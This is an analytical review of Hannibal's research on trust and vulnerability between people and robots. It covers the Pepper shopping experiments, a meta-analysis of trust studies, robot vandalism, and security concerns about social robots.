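Hannibal turns to Tolmeijer and colleagues for a practical response to abuse. They divide the failures that damage trust into four types. In a design failure, the robot does what its makers intended, but they intended the wrong thing. A system failure is a malfunction. In an expectation failure, the robot behaves correctly but surprises the user. A user failure is a person's misbehaviour, either deliberate, such as sabotage, or accidental, such as standing in the robot's way.

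They suggest several responses to deliberate misuse. The robot could ask the person to justify it, display an emotion, or call in an authority figure such as its owner, and its makers could redesign the interaction. For accidental misuse they recommend training, which Hanheide's virtual-reality glasses provide. They admit there was little or no research on any of this. They knew of only one study in which a robot displayed negative emotion. It did so through aggressive movements, which reduced abuse. They base the case for authority figures on research in shopping malls, where children who abused robots typically stopped only when they got bored or their parents intervened.

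Hannibal reports that Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest apology, showing emotion and involving authority figures as responses to misuse. They do not list apology, which is sensible because the robot is the one being mistreated. She also presents the suggestions as strategies for mutual trust, but Tolmeijer and colleagues define trust as a person's willingness to rely on a robot. For them, misuse matters only if it leads to another failure that lowers that willingness. Their suggestions might well protect a robot, but were not designed to help it trust people.

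The other response is to give robots some form of rights, which the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have discussed. Hannibal calls the idea controversial and does not adopt it. It would also do little for her argument. A right might deter some people from kicking robots, but the law can already punish someone who wrecks another person's machine, and the workers in Hanheide's story presumably knew they were not supposed to sabotage company equipment. Having rights would not make a robot any more capable of trust either.

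### What a robot's trust amounts to

Hannibal cites a single experiment to support the claim that researchers can study trust by robots. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) adapted a test that psychologists had used on 90 children aged three to five. The children had to find a sticker in one of two boxes, with advice from an adult who was either a helper or a "tricker". Only the five-year-olds could tell the two apart. In the robot version, a person placed a sticker on one of two marked positions on a table and told a Pepper robot where to look. Helpers always pointed to the right position, and trickers always pointed to the wrong one.

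Pepper blindly followed each person's advice six times and recorded the outcomes. Its software used these records to build a separate probability model of each person. When a known helper next pointed to a position, the model assigned a probability of 0.65 to looking there. When a known tricker pointed to a position, it assigned 0.65 to looking in the other one. Pepper therefore followed the helper's advice and did the opposite of what the tricker advised. A second version of the software, meant to resemble a younger child, was misled by the tricker.

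The researchers express the robot's trust in a person as a factor, T, which runs from −1 for a complete tricker to +1 for a complete helper. T is a rescaled version of p, the estimated chance that the person will point to the right position. Because p runs only from 0.25 to 0.75 in this model, T = 4p − 2. At T = 0 the robot chooses at random.

This is prediction of behaviour, as the tricker shows most clearly. Someone who always lies is as useful to Pepper as someone who always tells the truth, because both are perfectly consistent. A wrong guess about a sticker also does Pepper no harm, so the experiment includes uncertainty but neither the risk nor the vulnerability that Hannibal requires for trust.

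The software represents what the person believes as well as what the person does, which Vinanzi and colleagues say allows it to distinguish deceit from an honest mistake. This would help a robot that has to tell a saboteur from someone who has left a chair in the way. The experiment did not test this ability, though, because the participants had instructions either to help or to mislead, and the software appears to treat any wrong advice as deception.

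The software also uses past encounters to form a first impression of strangers, and it gives more weight to surprising events, such as a betrayal by someone who had always helped. In simulations, a robot that had mostly met trickers tended to distrust the next person it met. The researchers compare this to infants, who learn from the quality of their care whether the world is dependable. The robot carries over a set of weighted records, though, and its distrust is a lower estimate of the chance that the stranger's advice will be right.

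Hannibal hopes for robots "capable of acting out of trust", and for people and robots that each take account of the other's vulnerability. She concedes that a robot cannot expect this from people who set out to abuse it. The practical problem she starts from is much easier to solve, because good predictions would be enough. A robot that could estimate who was likely to kick it, and who was likely to help when it got stuck, could avoid the first person and ask the second for help.

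## What later research adds on vulnerability, trust and the abuse of robots

Few researchers have used the interview study. McKenna and colleagues cite it three times in their 2024 meta-analysis, mainly on the danger robots pose to people. They cite it as evidence that roboticists think their colleagues play down the physical risks of robots, and they use this to explain why it is hard to build trust in large, heavy robots. Hannibal's thirteen categories, by contrast, list what can go wrong for the robot. McKenna and colleagues agree with her that vulnerability has many facets, but the ones they name (perceived threat, self-disclosure and risk) all concern human vulnerability. They do not use her idea that a robot might need to trust people.

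### Vulnerable people in 21 experiments

McKenna and colleagues did a meta-analysis of experiments on trust in robots, pooling their results to estimate an average effect. Their search covered January 2011 to June 2020 and found 5,309 records. Screening left 85 studies, 64 of which they dropped for lack of usable data. They sorted the remaining 21 by what made the person vulnerable: relying on a robot of unknown competence, giving it personal information, playing a game for money, or being close to a large, heavy robot.

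With four extreme results excluded, the changes that experimenters made to their robots raised trust by about a third of a standard deviation overall. The average was 0.49 standard deviations in the studies of competence, 0.26 in those of personal information and of money, and 0.13 in those of large robots. Only the competence average was clearly different from zero. McKenna and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to build trust should concentrate on how well the robot performs when its user is unsure of it.

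The figures don't support that advice very well. The four categories did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.53). The competence category had fifteen results and the large-robot category had three, so the first could reach statistical significance while the second had little chance of doing so. The sorting was also rough. When the two researchers who did it disagreed, it was often because a robot's performance varied to some degree in all four kinds of study. They put the team experiment by Sebo and colleagues under competence, where it gave one of the larger effects (0.81). But that experiment compared vulnerable remarks with neutral ones, and the robot made the same number of mistakes in both conditions.

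A more basic problem with reading the result as an effect of vulnerability is that most of the pooled comparisons are between two versions of a robot or its behaviour, such as two voices or two kinds of gaze. Others compare a robot with a tablet, or people who had good past experience of a robot with people who had none. The category reflects only the kind of situation the person was in. To learn how vulnerability affects trust, researchers would have to compare more exposed people with less exposed ones, or at least ask people how exposed they felt.

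### Shopping with Pepper

Hannibal, Weiss and Charisi had planned for people to meet the robot Pepper in person, but the pandemic forced them to move the study online. In May and June 2020, while the expert interviews were still going on, participants completed an interactive survey in which Pepper, shown in photographs, helped them buy clothes. Each participant got one of three scenarios. In each, Pepper committed a small breach of trust and then tried and failed to make up for it.

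| Scenario | Pepper's breach | Valid responses | Discarded as incomplete | Average moral trust (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | left an expected discount out of the final price | 36 | 86 | 2.13 |
| Transparency | asked for irrelevant information to improve its advice | 32 | 151 | 3.13 |
| Privacy | offered to change the gender on the customer's account, then asked to reuse the answer for training | 30 | 127 | 3.61 |

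The trust scores come from the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire by Ullman and Malle. Respondents use half of its sixteen items to rate how reliable and capable the robot is, and the other half to rate how sincere and ethical it is. The second half measures moral trust, the study's closest measure of interpersonal trust.

People trusted Pepper least in the economy scenario, where it got the price wrong. This scenario and the privacy one differed significantly in how reliable and how ethical the robot seemed, and in moral trust as a whole. Hannibal suggests that a risk to money is easy to recognise. She also takes the low averages, all below 4, as a sign that the breaches lowered trust. That is harder to accept, because she didn't measure trust beforehand or include a Pepper that behaved well for comparison. The low scores could just mean that people don't think much of robot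 shop assistants. Hannibal left out the earlier measurement because, drawing on the trust researcher Guido Möllering, she reasons that people take trust for granted until something disturbs it, so a question about trust could itself make them doubtful.

About 30% of the people who began the economy scenario gave a valid response, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other two. If some people dropped out because Pepper annoyed them, the scores from those two scenarios come from the more patient participants, and the gap between economy and privacy may be smaller than it looks.

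The missing answers may be more informative than the averages. The questionnaire lets people mark an item as not fitting the robot, and Hannibal treated those answers as missing. Of the 98 participants, 73 got a score for the robot's abilities but only 61 got one for moral trust. Many people who were willing to judge whether Pepper was capable seem to have thought that words like "sincere" didn't apply to it. Hannibal claims that people extend interpersonal trust to robots with apparent agency. Some of these participants evidently did, but more than a third did not, or at least not on every item.

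The researchers also asked participants, as yes-or-no questions, whether they had ever felt vulnerable and whether the robot had failed to act in their interest. People who had not felt vulnerable rated Pepper as more reliable and more ethical. The differences were larger for the second question, where people who said the robot had failed to act in their interest gave it lower scores on every part of the trust measure.

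Hannibal acknowledges that both questions had faults. In one, some participants couldn't connect the word "vulnerable" with buying trousers, and the other contained a confusing negation. She reworded them for a follow-up study with Anna Dobrosovestnova and Weiss. The new version described feeling vulnerable as "feeling uncomfortable or experienced any negative emotions". The follow-up used only the privacy scenario, now with videos of Pepper in front of a picture of a shop. It received 32 valid responses between March and July 2021, and 11 participants gave an interview about a week later.

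With the new wording, 17 of the 32 said they had felt vulnerable, compared with 8 of 30 in the original privacy scenario. Those 17 gave lower scores than the others on everything except sincerity. Their average for reliability, for instance, was 2.58, against 4.46 for the others. This time, the question about the customer's interests made no significant difference to any score.

In the first experiment, trust was associated mostly with whether the robot seemed to be on the customer's side, but in the second, it was associated mostly with whether the customer had felt vulnerable. With so few participants, this difference may be due to chance, but the wording of the question is at least as likely a cause. The question counted any negative emotion as vulnerability, so it measured discomfort rather than exposure to harm. That would include irritation, and people who are irritated with a robot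 will naturally rate it lower.

### Using a robot without trusting it

Seven of the 17 people who had felt vulnerable said they would still deal with such a robot again, as did 7 of the 23 who thought it had acted against their benefit. Hannibal connects this with the "privacy paradox", the finding that people who say they care about privacy often give away their data for very little.

The comparison with the privacy paradox is loose, because the paradox is a gap between what people say and what they do, and these participants only said what they would do. Their reasons suggest a simpler explanation. Some thought the robot might be useful in another situation or might improve. One would use it "to test it and play around with it" but do the shopping alone. Another would use it only out of curiosity, without trusting it. Several interviewees said that little could go wrong when buying clothes,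 and one thought a medical situation might be different.

In the interviews a week later, Hannibal expected people to describe different vulnerabilities after some reflection than they had in the moment, a distinction she took from Coeckelbergh, but she found no such difference. One interviewee also rejected the idea of trusting Pepper because it was a machine, for which the criterion was "not so much trust, but maybe reliability". This was similar to the view of some of the roboticists she interviewed.

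The title of the 2021 paper comes from a participant's comment in the first experiment. They found vulnerability very uncomfortable but thought it might be less bad with a robot than with a person, because "the robot may not notice my discomfort as a friend would".

### Sharing a risk

The philosopher Zachary Daus (2021), in *Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction*, treats the same inability to perceive human vulnerability as a defect. The essay is independent of Hannibal's work and does not cite it. Daus accepts, based on the self-disclosure experiments, that a robot that expresses vulnerability probably gains people's trust. But he argues that to be good company, a robot would also have to perceive the vulnerability of the person it is with.

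The argument rests on a strict definition of mutual vulnerability, under which two parties must be vulnerable to the same risk, although it may hurt them in different ways. For example, a failed treatment can harm a patient's health and the doctor's professional standing. Two people who face separate risks are both vulnerable, but not mutually vulnerable. Daus gives the example of a manager who confides a fear of demotion to staff who don't share that risk, and sees no reason why they should trust the manager more for it.

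A shared risk produces trust because neither side can endanger the other without endangering itself. Daus finds this logic in Thomas Hobbes, whose sovereign punishes anyone who breaks a contract and so gives both parties something to lose. Daus then draws on Hannah Arendt to add that people who trust each other for this reason can tolerate surprises. If two colleagues both need a project to succeed, one of them can miss a deadline for a draft without the other concluding that the project is lost. Daus calls the resulting freedom relational autonomy.

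To give someone that freedom, a robot would have to work out how much the person really has at stake, which depends on facts such as whether a worker's career is already secure or whether they believe in the project. This is harder in companionship, because both sides stand to lose the relationship itself. Daus considers such a robot unrealistic for now and proposes that anyone who receives a companion robot from the state should also get a social worker. The recipient and the social worker would then share an interest in making the robot work.

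This definition is more useful than Hannibal's looser idea of vulnerability on both sides, because it shows what the scripted robots lacked. A tutor robot that says it is lonely shares no risk with the student. But the mechanism works only if each side has something to lose, and a robot loses nothing when a joint project fails. Daus does not address this difficulty. However well the robot read a person's situation, the person would still lack the reason for trust that a human colleague provides.

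A perceptive robot would also need a lot of information about people, which made some of Pepper's customers uneasy. Muravyov and Cila similarly ask whether it could become surveillance when a robot watches people's faces to notice its own mistakes, especially in workplaces and in care. They also point out that critics doubt whether a face reveals what someone feels. Daus concedes that some people feel freer with a robot because it won't judge them. The participant who was glad to go unnoticed seems to have been one of them.

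### Vandalism with a reason

Hannibal based her case for mutual trust on people who attack robots, whom she labelled "malicious". *Robot Vandalism*, a paper by Dobrosovestnova and colleagues from the March 2026 HRI conference in Edinburgh, questions that kind of label. It argues that researchers mostly treat the destruction of robots as senseless or immoral, and so respond with sturdier designs or lessons for users. Drawing on sociological theories of vandalism, it examines the destruction of the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia in 2015, the vandalism of a Knightscope K5 robot in San Francisco in 2017, and the burning of Waymo driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025. It argues that some such acts are political and belong to wider social conflicts.

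Three notorious cases show that political vandalism exists, though not how common it is. The workers in Hannibal's interviews who sabotaged robots to avoid being outperformed fit this category fairly well, as do milder forms of resistance. Muravyov and Cila describe how, after Starship put delivery robots on American university campuses, some students used them in pranks and others started a petition against them. They argue that these students were negotiating the robots' place in a shared space, and that companies are too quick to dismiss such objections as hostility to innovation.

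If this is right, it complicates the idea that a robot must judge people's intentions towards it. Someone who burns a driverless car in protest may strongly object to the company that runs it without having any feelings about the car. Pepper's customers also connected the robot with the people behind it. One wrote, "It's obviously acting for the store, not me," and another distrusted its developers' motives.

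### Whose knowledge of failure

In *Designing with Fallibility* (2026), which is also relevant to Hannibal's choice of experts, Muravyov and Cila argue that research on robot failure routinely treats designers as the people who know and users as a source of data. Researchers decide what counts as an error and how severe it is, then record the user's gaze or laughter in response. In one experiment on failure severity, the researchers excluded four participants because they could not be sure that these participants had noticed the failure. The exclusion was methodologically reasonable, but it removed from the data anyone for whom the robot had perhaps not failed at all.

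Their best evidence comes from ethnographic studies of care homes. When a robot there fails to respond or starts talking at the wrong moment, care workers often restart it, explain what happened and calm the residents. These workers know a great deal about how robots fail, but their knowledge seldom reaches the research literature.

Hannibal's study fits the pattern, though she gave reasons for preferring experts and proposed a later survey of lay people. The effect is clearest in her perspective-taking category. Graf saw care-home staff using robots wrongly. A care worker might instead have described a robot that didn't fit the ward's routine, and Hannibal might then have had a category for robots that make work for other people. Muravyov and Cila chose their literature to develop an argument, not to survey the field systematically, so they can't say how widespread the bias is, but Hannibal's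 list of interviewees is enough to show it in her study.

### Technical weaknesses, and trust as one of them

Later research on street robots supports some of the experts' technical complaints. Muravyov and Cila cite research by Yu and colleagues on delivery robots that misread pedestrians' behaviour because their designers relied on simplified assumptions about how people move. This is similar to Piater's complaint that robots go wrong as soon as something unexpected happens. The assumptions came from experiments that were much more orderly than a real pavement, which suggests that part of the weakness lies in how engineers test robots.

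Security has become a larger concern as robots have gained more connections. In *Exploring the Safety, Trust, Psychosocial, Legal, and Economic Impact of Cyber Attacks*, Morgan, Herath and colleagues (2026) proposed a workshop for the same Edinburgh conference, where teams would work through imagined attacks and their effects on the people who live with the robot. They call security the "non-negotiable foundation" of both trust and safety. They argue that a breach threatens people physically and can destroy their trust immediately, perhaps permanently. This agrees with what Zillich and Schaefer-Lay told Hannibal, but the paper is a research proposal and offers no new measurements.

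On this view, a robot's vulnerability only harms trust, and the engineers are right to want to remove it. This is hard to dispute for hacking, which can let a stranger take over the robot.

In her dissertation, Hannibal describes an experiment in which researchers used a social robot under their control to put pressure on people. Some of them gave the robot access to guarded spaces, told it personal information or went into unsafe situations. The attack depended on people doing what the robot asked, so a designer who makes a robot easier to trust also makes it more useful to an attacker. The researchers concluded that such misuse may be harder to spot in robots with social skills and human-like features, the same features that led others in the field to speak of interpersonal trust in robots.
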